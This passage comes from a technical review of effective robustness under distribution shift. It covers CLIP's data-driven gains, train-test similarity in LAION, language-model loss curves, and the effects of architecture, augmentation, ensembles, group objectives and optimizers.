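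Everything so far compares CLIP with ImageNet models at equal ImageNet accuracy. But ImageNet is familiar territory for one group and less so for the other. Shi and colleagues showed what happens when the roles are reversed. They built a test set from YFCC by matching captions to class names, and compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC:

- At equal ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models generally do better on ImageNetV2.
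- At equal YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet models mostly do better on ImageNetV2.

Each group looks more robust when the reference is the other group's data, because a model scores lower on kinds of images it hasn't trained on. A lower reference score lowers the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for the model, which raises its ρ.

Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both accuracies at once. With x for accuracy on the first ID test set and y for accuracy on the second, the baseline becomes

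β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b),

which is a plane on logit axes instead of a line. The rest of the definition of ρ stays the same.

In an invented example, the plane has w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.3. A model trained on ImageNet scores 75% on ImageNet and 55% on YFCC, and a model trained on YFCC scores 55% and 75%. The plane predicts 58.7% OOD accuracy for both, and if both score that, neither has any effective robustness by the new measure. Someone who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would see the 55% model match the 75% model under the shift and conclude that training on YFCC had made it far more robust.

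In the real data, most of CLIP's advantage disappears. The table gives average ρ over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in points.

| Comparison | Models | ρ, ImageNet as the only reference | ρ, two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | CLIP trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
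| | CLIP trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Shi and colleagues fitted each baseline to all the models together, including CLIP, which is why the ImageNet models have negative values in the third column. The gap between the groups, which is more informative than either value alone, shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.7 for YFCC and from 11.0 points to almost nothing for LAION. The plane also fits much better than the line. For the models in the LAION comparison, R² on ImageNet-R rises from 0.22 to 0.98.

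A second predictor can only improve the fit to the models used for fitting, so models left out of the fit are a fairer test. Shi and colleagues tested some of these, including published CLIP models trained on LAION. With the second predictor, the average ρ of the left-out models fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. Their ρ was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, partly offset in the average by values of about −1.3 on sketches and ObjectNet.

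SLIP models, which are trained with SimCLR's objective added to CLIP's, kept more of their advantage. Those trained on YFCC averaged +3.2 points of effective robustness, while ordinary CLIP models from the same developers, also trained on YFCC, averaged −1.3. If this held up, it would show that the training objective can raise effective robustness with the data held fixed. But the gain varied a lot between models, and Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, partly because SimCLR's altered images may amount to different training data. They are similarly cautious about WiSE-FT, a fine-tuning method that kept an average of 4.7 points on LAION models.

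Whether CLIP's robustness counts as real depends on the purpose. If someone is choosing between two models with equal ImageNet accuracy to use on drawings, the one trained on LAION will do better, and the two-reference measure doesn't change that. But the measure does undermine the claim that such a model loses less accuracy than expected on data unlike its own training data.

Using the LAION test set as the baseline may also understate CLIP's robustness. If the set contains drawings, accuracy on it is partly accuracy on drawings, so using it to predict accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch would remove some of the effect being measured. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the "OOD" test sets may be more familiar to models trained on web-scale data. Researchers can check this by looking at the training images.

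### Copies of the test images, or just more drawings?

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared test images with LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train open versions of CLIP. They measured the cosine similarity between images' encodings from a trained CLIP image encoder. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP is also more accurate on test images that have close matches. It classified 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when that image was practically a copy.

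This correlation isn't conclusive, since sketches that are common on the web may also be easier to recognise. The researchers therefore took a version of LAION with about 200 million images, from which they had already removed duplicates, deleted the images similar to the test images, and retrained CLIP on the rest. For each test image, they found the closest match in the ImageNet training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that match. This left the test images no closer to LAION than to ImageNet.

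Accuracy dropped on some of the test sets but only slightly overall, so near copies of the test images are not the main reason for CLIP's results. The study also found that CLIP did about as well when trained on a subset of 100 million LAION images as when trained on the whole collection. The subset left out the images least similar to six ImageNet test sets. This result fits the finding of Nguyen and colleagues that the choice of data matters more than its amount.

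However, pruning by similarity to particular test images leaves behind other images in the same style. A sketch of a violin that resembles no sketch in the test set stays in the training data and can still teach a model to interpret sketches. In a follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured how many such images there were. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept fine texture, and used the labels to train and check classifiers that sorted the rest. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that about 98% of the images placed in a category belonged there.

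Even by this strict standard, 6.4% of the pruned collection, or about 12 million images, were renditions. The same classifiers found only about 5,000 in the ImageNet training set. The earlier pruning had removed the closest matches to the test images but left most of the drawings and paintings in place.

In the follow-up, the researchers then trained CLIP on LAION-Natural, 57 million images selected to include only natural ones. This model did noticeably worse on renditions. When they mixed natural images and renditions in different proportions, effective robustness on each kind fell between the values for the two pure sets, much as it had for mixtures of YFCC and LAION. They conclude that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of out-of-distribution generalization.

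For drawings and paintings, that conclusion is well supported. The two studies suggest that CLIP needs to have seen many sketches to do well on test sketches, but not near copies of them. The conclusion explains less of the gain on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs. Shi and colleagues found that LAION models still score about 6 points higher there than ImageNet models with equal ImageNet accuracy. LAION may contain more photographs like ObjectNet's, but the studies of renditions don't test this.

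Udandarao et al. (2024), in *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, counted how often concepts occur in CLIP's pretraining data. Zero-shot accuracy rose linearly as the frequency of a concept grew exponentially. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds ten points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another ten. A few drawings in a web collection would therefore probably not help much, but 12 million could.

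### Loss curves in language models

Researchers can run a similar test on language models. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower loss means better prediction. Researchers can plot a model's loss on one collection of text against its loss on another, as the image studies plot OOD against ID accuracy.

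Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models at different points in training. They found that the losses generally follow a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x and L_y are a model's losses on the two data sets. E_x and E_y are estimates of the lowest losses such a model could reach with unlimited size and data, given its pretraining set. K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 0.8, for example, halving L_x − E_x cuts L_y − E_y by about 43%. The fit is poorer for some models early in training, when losses are high.

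The researchers then changed one part of the training set-up at a time and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. To put a number on the change, they calculated the area between the old and new curves over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte, a unit that makes models with different tokenizers comparable. (A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens.)

| What changed | Options compared | Area between curves |
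|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Llama and GPT (transformers), Mamba (a state-space model) | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | Mainly vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | 0.01 |
| Model size | About 60 to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Cosine or WSD schedule, learning rate 0.0003 or 0.003, weight decay 0.033 or 0.1 | 0.02 |

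Dividing each area by the width of the interval gives an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte for changes to the data and about 0.01 for other changes.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues set out to compare Adam with AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, but they excluded most of their Adam runs because these failed to converge. Their optimizer result therefore compares only schedules, two learning rates and two weight decay values under AdamW. It can't show whether a different optimizer would give a different curve, and they didn't test a non-adaptive one such as plain stochastic gradient descent.

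The objection of Shi and colleagues applies here as well. The main plots use loss on FineWeb-Edu as the horizontal axis for every model, including those that trained on something else. The overall picture stayed the same with C4 on that axis. A better check is to compare models by their average loss over five validation sets, which include FineWeb-Edu, C4 and The Pile. The largest models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 happen to be almost equal on this average:

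| Model | Pretraining data | Average validation loss | Average test loss | Loss on MMLU | Loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

At nearly equal validation loss, changing the data shifts the average test loss by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba, while changing the architecture shifts it by 0.16 or less. At least in this comparison, the data still has an effect when the reference is broader.

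Most of it comes from one test, though, MMLU, which consists of exam questions on academic subjects, and FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages. On HellaSwag, where the task is to predict the likely continuation of an everyday scene, the C4 models are slightly better. As with the six image sources, the best data depend on the test, and data that resemble the test help.

Architecture also has some effect. The Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu both have a loss of 2.90 on that data set, but on the science questions of ARC-Easy, Llama's loss is 5.73 and Mamba's is 5.27. Averages over many tests can hide differences of this size.

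Mayilvahanan and colleagues also point to two possible exceptions. Some published models deviated from the curves of the researchers' own models despite having the same architecture and pretraining data. One difference was that the published models used weight tying, where the same parameters represent tokens at the input and the output. The researchers did not test whether this was the cause. The other possible exception is a training method that Saunshi and colleagues described in 2024, which starts with a shallow network and adds layers during training, initialized from the existing ones. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, this method markedly changes how prediction loss translates into accuracy on later tasks, which changes in size and learning rate did not do.

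### Why a loss curve is not an accuracy line

The language-model result is about loss, so it doesn't show that "accuracy on the line" holds for text. Loss and accuracy are different measures, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

The test losses above depend only on the probability a model gives the correct answer. Suppose that probability rises from 20% to 30% during training, while the probability of one wrong answer rises from 10% to 40%. The loss falls from 1.61 to 1.20, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong. In a less extreme case from the study, a Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, followed the power law well, although the model's accuracy never rose above chance.

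Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analysed the mismatch for perplexity, a standard score for language models that is the exponential of the average loss. They considered a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ. Its average loss is

−a · log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) · log γ.

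Choosing between models by loss can favor the less accurate one. A model with 80% accuracy that is always 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. One with 85% accuracy that is always 99% confident has a loss of 0.70, because each mistake made with 99% confidence adds a lot to the loss.

Conversely, averaging loss over long texts can hide errors. If a model has to copy 1,000 bits and assigns a probability of only 1% to the correct value of one bit, the copy is wrong, but the mistake adds less than 0.005 to the average loss. Veličković and colleagues proved a more general result for a wide class of transformers. If such a model can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence, there are other sequences that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity.

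They also tested how well loss tracks performance under a distribution shift. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (the parity task), using strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and tested each on new strings of familiar lengths and on strings of 128 bits. On the familiar lengths, lower loss went with a higher F1 score, with a correlation of −0.94. On the long strings, the correlation was slightly or clearly positive, meaning higher loss tended to go with better performance, and the checkpoint that performed best had one of the highest losses.

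Parity is a small artificial task, chosen because transformers are known to do poorly on longer strings, so it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary text. It does show that the link between loss and accuracy can fail on data unlike the training data, which is where a study of robustness needs it. The loss curves are therefore good evidence that pretraining data affect what a language model predicts well, and that the tested changes of size, schedule and learning rate have little effect. To find out whether those changes affect effective robustness, someone would have to plot the accuracies.

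## Do architecture, augmentation or robust training objectives help?

Changing the architecture, augmentation or training objective rarely lifts a model far above the line on ImageNetV2. But on drawings, paintings and other renditions, several of these changes raise accuracy more than ID accuracy predicts, even with the same training images. As before, a useful change must both raise OOD accuracy (positive τ) and make it higher than ID accuracy predicts (positive ρ).

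### Models built to be robust

The testbed of Taori and colleagues includes 86 models whose developers tried to make them robust by training with adversarial perturbations or data augmentation, or by modifying the architecture. Many of these models are well above the line on synthetic shifts, as their developers intended, but robustness to synthetic shifts hardly predicts robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the testbed's non-standard models, ρ on ImageNetV2 has a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

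A few individual models show what these methods cost. All the models in this table are versions of ResNet-50.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Approximate τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | −0.8 | 0 |
| With fog | 71.8% | −0.8 | −5 |
| With random noise (randomized smoothing) | 70.3% | +0.3 | −5 |
| With motion blur | 67.5% | +1.5 | −7 |
| With adversarial perturbations | 62.4% | +0.5 | −14 |
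| Stylized, with local texture removed | 60.2% | +1.4 | −15 |

The values of τ are approximate because they combine each model's ρ with the raw ImageNet line from the first section. The networks trained on motion blur and stylized images are a little over two points higher, relative to the line, than the ordinary ResNet-50, but are much less accurate on ImageNetV2 because their ID accuracy fell so far.

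One architecture change, adding low-pass filters to smooth the network's internal signals, didn't help on ImageNetV2 either. ResNet-18 has a ρ of +0.5 without the filters and between −0.5 and −0.1 with them.

Robustness to some individual corruptions predicts natural robustness better than average robustness over all of them. The correlation with ρ on ImageNetV2 reaches 0.56 for brightness and 0.55 for colour saturation. But training on images with these corruptions doesn't make a model correspondingly more robust to natural shifts. One model trained on altered saturation loses 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changes, while an ordinary model loses 12. On neighbouring video frames, the model trained on altered saturation loses 18 points and the ordinary model loses 19.

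Augmentation can also raise or lower ID accuracy, which makes raw comparisons of OOD accuracy misleading. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that AugMix, which blends differently altered copies of an image, raised ID accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.3% to 95.6% but left it almost unchanged on ImageNet. DeepAugment lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.4 points. On the ImageNetV2 line, a drop of that size corresponds to a loss of about 4.9 points of OOD accuracy, so DeepAugment would need a ρ of about 4.9 points just to match the OOD accuracy of a model trained without it.

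### Adversarial training on video frames

Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss that a small change to each image can cause:

minimize over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label and L for the loss. At each step, the training program searches for a perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that maximizes the current network's loss. It then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image.

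One natural shift resembles this quite closely. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust contain short runs of video frames that a person would find nearly identical. A model's ID accuracy is its accuracy on one anchor frame per run. Its OOD accuracy is its accuracy on the worst frame among the anchor's neighbours, so a single mistake makes the run a failure.

Adversarially trained models have an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, but the average τ for the ResNet-50 versions is −8.5 and −0.7, respectively. If a model has a ρ of about 7 and a τ of about −8, its loss of ordinary accuracy has lowered the accuracy the line predicts under shift by about 15 points. Adversarial training makes predictions steadier from frame to frame, but on ImageNet-Vid-Robust the ordinary networks are right so much more often that they are still more accurate on the worst frames.

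### Gains on renditions

ImageNet-R is where the robustness methods do best. The table gives the clearest exceptions among models trained without extra data.

| Method | How it changes training | ρ on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment with AugMix, ResNeXt-101 | Adds images made by an image-to-image network with distorted weights and activations, and blends altered copies | +11.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix, ResNet-50 | The same | +10.2 |
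| AdvProp | Trains on adversarial images along with ordinary ones | +7.5 |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | Trains on adversarial images and adds layers that clean up the network's internal features | +22.7 |

The feature-denoising model also has a τ of +5.7, so it passes both tests despite its lower ImageNet accuracy. AdvProp reaches 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy of any model trained without extra data, though part of that comes from the strong network it starts from.

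The same methods do little for robustness on rebuilt test sets. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The three adversarially trained models from the feature denoising paper have an effective robustness (ρ) between −0.1 and +0.6 on ImageNetV2.

This is likely because these methods change which features a network relies on. A drawing of a violin keeps the outline but loses the grain of the wood, so a network that identifies violins by their grain will fail on the drawing, while one that uses the outline may still recognize it. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fine patterns that a tiny perturbation can alter, and DeepAugment distorts images in ways that make such patterns less reliable. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs in which the grain is still visible, so relying less on it doesn't help there.

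In support of this account, robustness to corruptions has a correlation of 0.76 with ρ on ImageNet-R among models that use robustness methods other than adversarial training. But DeepAugment's distorted pictures may look somewhat like paintings. If so, the method works partly by making the test images more familiar, as drawings in web data do for CLIP. The published values of ρ aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

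### Matching the frequencies of the shift

In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues treated images as sums of waves to study when augmentation helps. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Changing an image's brightness mostly affects low frequencies, and adding noise affects many high ones.

The experiment used three network designs for CIFAR-10, trained without augmentation, with AugMix or with Gaussian noise. Each design had many pruned versions, with 50% to 95% of the weights removed. For each design and type of training, a line relating OOD accuracy to ID accuracy was fitted across the pruned versions. The table shows how well ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy, as an average R² over the three designs.

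| Test images | No augmentation | AugMix | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

OOD accuracy was higher, and easier to predict, when the frequencies in the training images matched those in the test images. Training on Gaussian noise produced a tight linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on Gaussian noise, and AugMix did the same for blur. We would expect this if augmentation works by making the shift smaller, because a noisy test image is hardly out of distribution for a network trained on noisy images. But developers have to know in advance which shift to imitate.

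Pruning could also move networks off the line, but again mainly on synthetic shifts. One family of methods, which searches for a good subnetwork among a network's initial random weights, made models more robust to high-frequency corruptions. On Gaussian noise the fitted slope was negative (−1.16), so the pruned networks with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on the noisy data.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for a property that might explain why robust ImageNet models are robust. They gradually replaced either the strengths (amplitudes) or the positions (phases) of the waves that make up an image with those of another image, and measured how abruptly a model's predictions changed. Models whose predictions changed more smoothly tended to have higher OOD accuracy. Among 33 CLIP models, sensitivity to phase changes accounted for 93% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy,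 compared with only 31% for ID accuracy.

That possible explanation of CLIP's robustness doesn't carry over to other models. Among the 33 models not based on CLIP, the trend on ImageNet-R was reversed, with less smooth predictions going with higher accuracy, though the relationship was weak (R² of 0.36). The CLIP models were also far from independent, because the researchers made them by blending the weights of only three pairs of networks. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and conclude that no single measure explains robustness on every shift.

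### Transformers and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks apply small filters across an image, while vision transformers cut it into patches and let each patch draw information from all the others. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared a small transformer, DeiT-S, with a convolutional network of similar size, ResNet-50. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost identical, at 76.8% and 76.9%, but DeiT-S did better by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, 9.9 on ImageNet-C and 4.7 on Stylized-ImageNet.

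This comparison matches the models on accuracy, but the choice of test sets weakens it. The filtering of ImageNet-A puts any ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, and the other two shifts are synthetic. The training recipes also differed, because the transformer needed strong augmentation to train well and the ResNet had none.

Bai and colleagues concluded that the training recipe had only subtle effects on these three test sets, but it had a very large effect in another of their tests, where an attacker pasted patches of texture onto the images. DeiT-S scored 47.7% on that test and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Adding two of the transformer's augmentations to the ResNet's training raised its score to 52.4% and left its clean accuracy at 76.7%. One of these augmentations, CutMix, resembles the attack because it pastes pieces of one image into another.

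Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, removed the difference in recipes by training every network with the transformer's recipe for 300 epochs. They also kept the amount of computation similar. Their results include two pairs of networks with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
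|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 41.9% | 29.1% | 16.2% | 42.8% |
| ResNet-DW | 79.7% | 41.3% | 29.1% | 10.6% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 39.2% | 27.7% | 9.9% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-DW with 16-pixel patches | 78.5% | 44.8% | 32.0% | 17.0% | 44.3% |

ResNet-DW is a ResNet whose filters each process a single channel. It does about as well as the transformer on renditions and sketches, and clearly worse only on the synthetic shifts. So the natural shifts tested here give little evidence that attention itself makes a network more robust.

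The first layer of the network does matter. A normal ResNet begins with overlapping filters, while a transformer begins by cutting the image into separate squares. Wang and colleagues gave four types of ResNet the transformer's first layer, with squares 16 pixels wide. All four lost 1.2 to 2.1 points of accuracy on ImageNet but gained 1.3 to 3.5 points on ImageNet-R and 1.1 to 3.0 points on sketches.

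These changes have a positive τ. The networks did better under shift while their ID accuracy fell, so they must also have moved up relative to any rising line. This is some of the best evidence that architecture can add effective robustness with the data and recipe fixed. Stylized-ImageNet accuracy also rose in all four networks, which fits the idea that relying less on texture helps networks recognize renditions. But each result comes from one trained network, and the comparison doesn't include ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so it doesn't show whether the gain extends beyond changes of style.

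Removing some of the activation layers, the nonlinear steps between filters, also helped. In one network, keeping only the first of the three in each block raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.0% to 80.7% and ImageNet-R accuracy from 41.9% to 45.3%. The best layer to keep varied between networks, and keeping the wrong one often lowered ImageNet accuracy by about ten points, so the choice has to be tuned for each network.

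The training recipe can matter more than the network family. Dünkel and colleagues compared classifiers of similar size, trained on the same data, on images they generated with changes in weather and style. Their score measures how much accuracy a model loses relative to AlexNet, so lower is better. VMamba, a state-space network that processes an image as a sequence without attention, scored 0.574. The transformer DeiT3 scored 0.610, the convolutional network ConvNeXt 0.686 and ResNet-152 0.790. An ordinary vision transformer, similar in design to DeiT3 but trained with an older recipe, scored worst, at 0.926.

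DeiT3 was more robust than ConvNeXt by this measure despite a lower ID accuracy, and VMamba's ID accuracy was comparable to that of the others. But the gap between the two transformers is larger than the gap between DeiT3 and either convolutional network. The study also found that transformers that first learned from ImageNet without labels scored between 0.636 and 0.732, much better than the supervised transformer with the older recipe. DeiT3, which was trained only with labels, did better than all of them, so the weak baseline may explain much of their advantage.

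Raw OOD accuracy is even harder to interpret. *CLIMP* (2026) replaces CLIP's image transformer with Mamba, another state-space network. Its best version averages 35.2% on five ImageNet variants, 2.0 points above the best transformer. The two Mamba versions lead by 2.6 and 3.1 points on ImageNetV2, but the transformer leads on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. About three more points of ordinary ImageNet accuracy would produce a similar lead on ImageNetV2. The lead therefore supports the paper's claim that architecture can outweigh data for robustness only if the models' ordinary accuracies are equal.

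### Changes within the transformer

Ho and colleagues' search benchmark comes closer to holding ID accuracy fixed, because its 3,000 transformer designs differ little in accuracy on ordinary images. In the group with the largest networks, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was only 0.56 points on ImageNet but 7.99 points on ImageNet-D, a set of difficult computer-generated pictures.

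Some of that range is noise, because ImageNet-D has only about 4,800 images and the best and worst of 1,000 equally good networks could differ by several points by chance. But OOD accuracy also correlated with design choices, most strongly with width, the number of values that the network uses to represent each patch. The correlation was 0.19 for depth and below 0.1 for the number of attention heads and for the size of the layers between attention steps.

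Ho and colleagues then widened a standard transformer, ViT-B-32, from 768 to 840 values per patch. ImageNet-R accuracy rose from 41.6% to 48.3%, higher than the 44.3% of a standard model with three times as many parameters. They give no ImageNet accuracies for this comparison, so the 6.7-point gain is a τ, and higher ImageNet accuracy could account for some or all of it. In another experiment, wider networks did better on images containing only high frequencies. Ho and colleagues suggest that this is why width helps, but again the experiment does not show that frequency is the cause.

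*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) shows how easily an effect of training length can be mistaken for an effect of the method. Ponnock trained small transformers from scratch to copy a teacher network's attention maps, which record how much each image patch draws on every other. Earlier work had found that such students nearly match a fine-tuned copy of the teacher in ID accuracy but are less robust. Ponnock found the same robustness gap on 100 ImageNet classes when a rule stopped each run after its ID accuracy levelled off. Three runs that differed only in their random seed stopped as much as 145 epochs apart.

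When Ponnock trained the students for their full schedule, the gap fell below the preset threshold in two of the three seeds. Comparisons at equal in-distribution accuracy gave the same result. Ponnock also added a penalty that made different patches attend to different parts of the image. This changed the attention maps substantially but had no detectable effect on robustness at matched accuracy. Each comparison had noise of half a point to a point, so the study could have missed a small effect.

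The study's result also depends on how effective robustness is defined. Ponnock defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and this ratio rose steadily the longer a student trained. Distance from a fitted line, however, fell with longer training. Like the score that Hesse and colleagues used, the ratio can rise even when a model stays on the line. On the invented baseline from the first section, it is 0.81 at 70% ID accuracy and 0.85 at 80%.

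### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks, and it usually does better than any of them on both ordinary and shifted data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether the gain under shift is larger than the ensemble's higher in-distribution accuracy predicts.

In one study, ensembles of four networks fell on the same line as single models. The ensembles were built from ten network designs trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with five random seeds per design, and were compared with 137 single CIFAR-10 models and 78 single ImageNet models. Lines fitted separately to the ensembles and the single models had coefficients that differed by at most 1%, on shifts that included CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2. Ensembling therefore raises accuracy under shift (positive τ), but only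 by about as much as the gain in ordinary accuracy predicts (ρ of about zero).

Abe and colleagues also built ensembles from random sets of four models with similar accuracy but often different architectures, because different kinds of network should make different mistakes. These ensembles had no effective robustness either. Three methods that use less compute by imitating an ensemble within one network also had none.

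An image-by-image comparison suggests that this is because averaging networks has much the same effect as training a bigger one. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single wider network had nearly the same average error as each other on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. Their improvements over one ResNet-18 were also largely on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. This matches Mania and Sra's observation that better models correctly classify most of the images that worse ones do, plus some others. The study doesn't cover renditions, where models with equal in-distribution accuracy differ more.

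### Objectives that use groups or domains

Ordinary training (ERM) minimizes the average loss, so it can accept a high loss on a small group of examples in return for a lower one elsewhere. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of the average loss in g.

ColoredMNIST shows how group DRO can help. Colour agrees with the label on an average of 85% of the training images, and the digit's shape agrees with it on 75%. Suppose someone has marked the training images on which colour and label disagree. A classifier that follows colour gets every image in the larger group right and every image in the smaller group wrong, while one that follows shape gets 75% right in both. ERM favours colour because its average accuracy is higher, but group DRO favours shape, which still predicts the label after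 the shift, because its worst-group accuracy is 75% instead of 0%.

The result depends on the choice of groups. If the groups are just the two training domains, colour is right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, while shape is right only 75% of the time in each, so group DRO also learns to use colour. Knowing which domain an image came from helps only if the shortcut fails badly in at least one of the groups.

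Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which ColoredMNIST was built to test, can use those two domains. It looks for features whose optimal classifier is the same in every training domain. Colour fails this condition because its optimal log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, in one domain and ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, in the other. Shape is right 75% of the time in both domains, so its log-odds are 1.1 in each. IRM should therefore keep shape and discard colour, without anyone marking the images on which colour misleads.

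These advantages have been hard to find on the usual benchmarks. In the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz described earlier, tuned ERM matched or beat all eight specialized algorithms. However, on benchmarks where the shortcut still works, a method can't score higher by avoiding it.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) also finds that pretraining matters much more than the algorithm. On controlled data sets, four architectures averaged 57.3% when trained from scratch and 80.7% with pretraining, while CausIRL, an algorithm designed for OOD generalization, scored 57.6% and 80.8%. On real-world data sets, the architectures averaged 51.0% and 67.0%, and CausIRL scored 48.9% and 65.9%. These scores don't control for ID accuracy, but they make a large benefit from the algorithm unlikely. Pretraining can also change how architectures rank. On the real-world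 data, the transformer scored below ResNet-18 when trained from scratch and 9 points above it after pretraining.

The evidence is better where researchers have group labels for training. Taori and colleagues cite work in which DRO raised vision models' accuracy on their worst group and made them rely less on spurious correlations. Their testbed contains no DRO models, because they knew of none trained on ImageNet, so it provides no effective robustness (ρ) for group DRO on ImageNetV2. Higher worst-group accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean effective robustness. On FMoW, accuracy in the worst region follows a line too, so models trained with a group objective would have to score above that line.

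## Does the optimizer matter at equal in-distribution accuracy?

The choice of optimizer can matter, but which one does better varies between studies, and there is little sign of any effect where models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies fall close to a line. An optimizer is the rule for updating a network's weights using the gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. In the largest comparison of optimizers under distribution shift, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum did better than Adam, but in a fine-tuning study from the same year, AdamW, a close relative of Adam, did better than SGD.

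### What the optimizers do differently

SGD computes the gradient g on a small batch of examples and moves the weights θ against it. With momentum, part of each step carries over into the next:

v_t = γ · v_{t−1} + η · g_t, and θ_t = θ_{t−1} − v_t.

Here η is the learning rate and γ sets how much of the previous step carries over to the next. Every weight has the same learning rate, so weights with larger gradients move further.

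Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m_t = β₁ · m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) · g_t, and s_t = β₂ · s_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) · g_t².

It then divides one by the square root of the other:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η · m_t / (√s_t + ε).

(A small correction for the averages starting at zero is left out.) The division makes the steps for different weights roughly equal in size, and the constant ε prevents division by zero. AdamW also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step to shrink it, where λ is the weight decay, and keeps this shrinkage separate from the division.

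Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list. It factors the averaged gradient into UΣVᵀ, which splits it into separate directions with strengths Σ. It then sets all the non-zero strengths to 1 and moves the weights by η · UVᵀ, where η is the learning rate.

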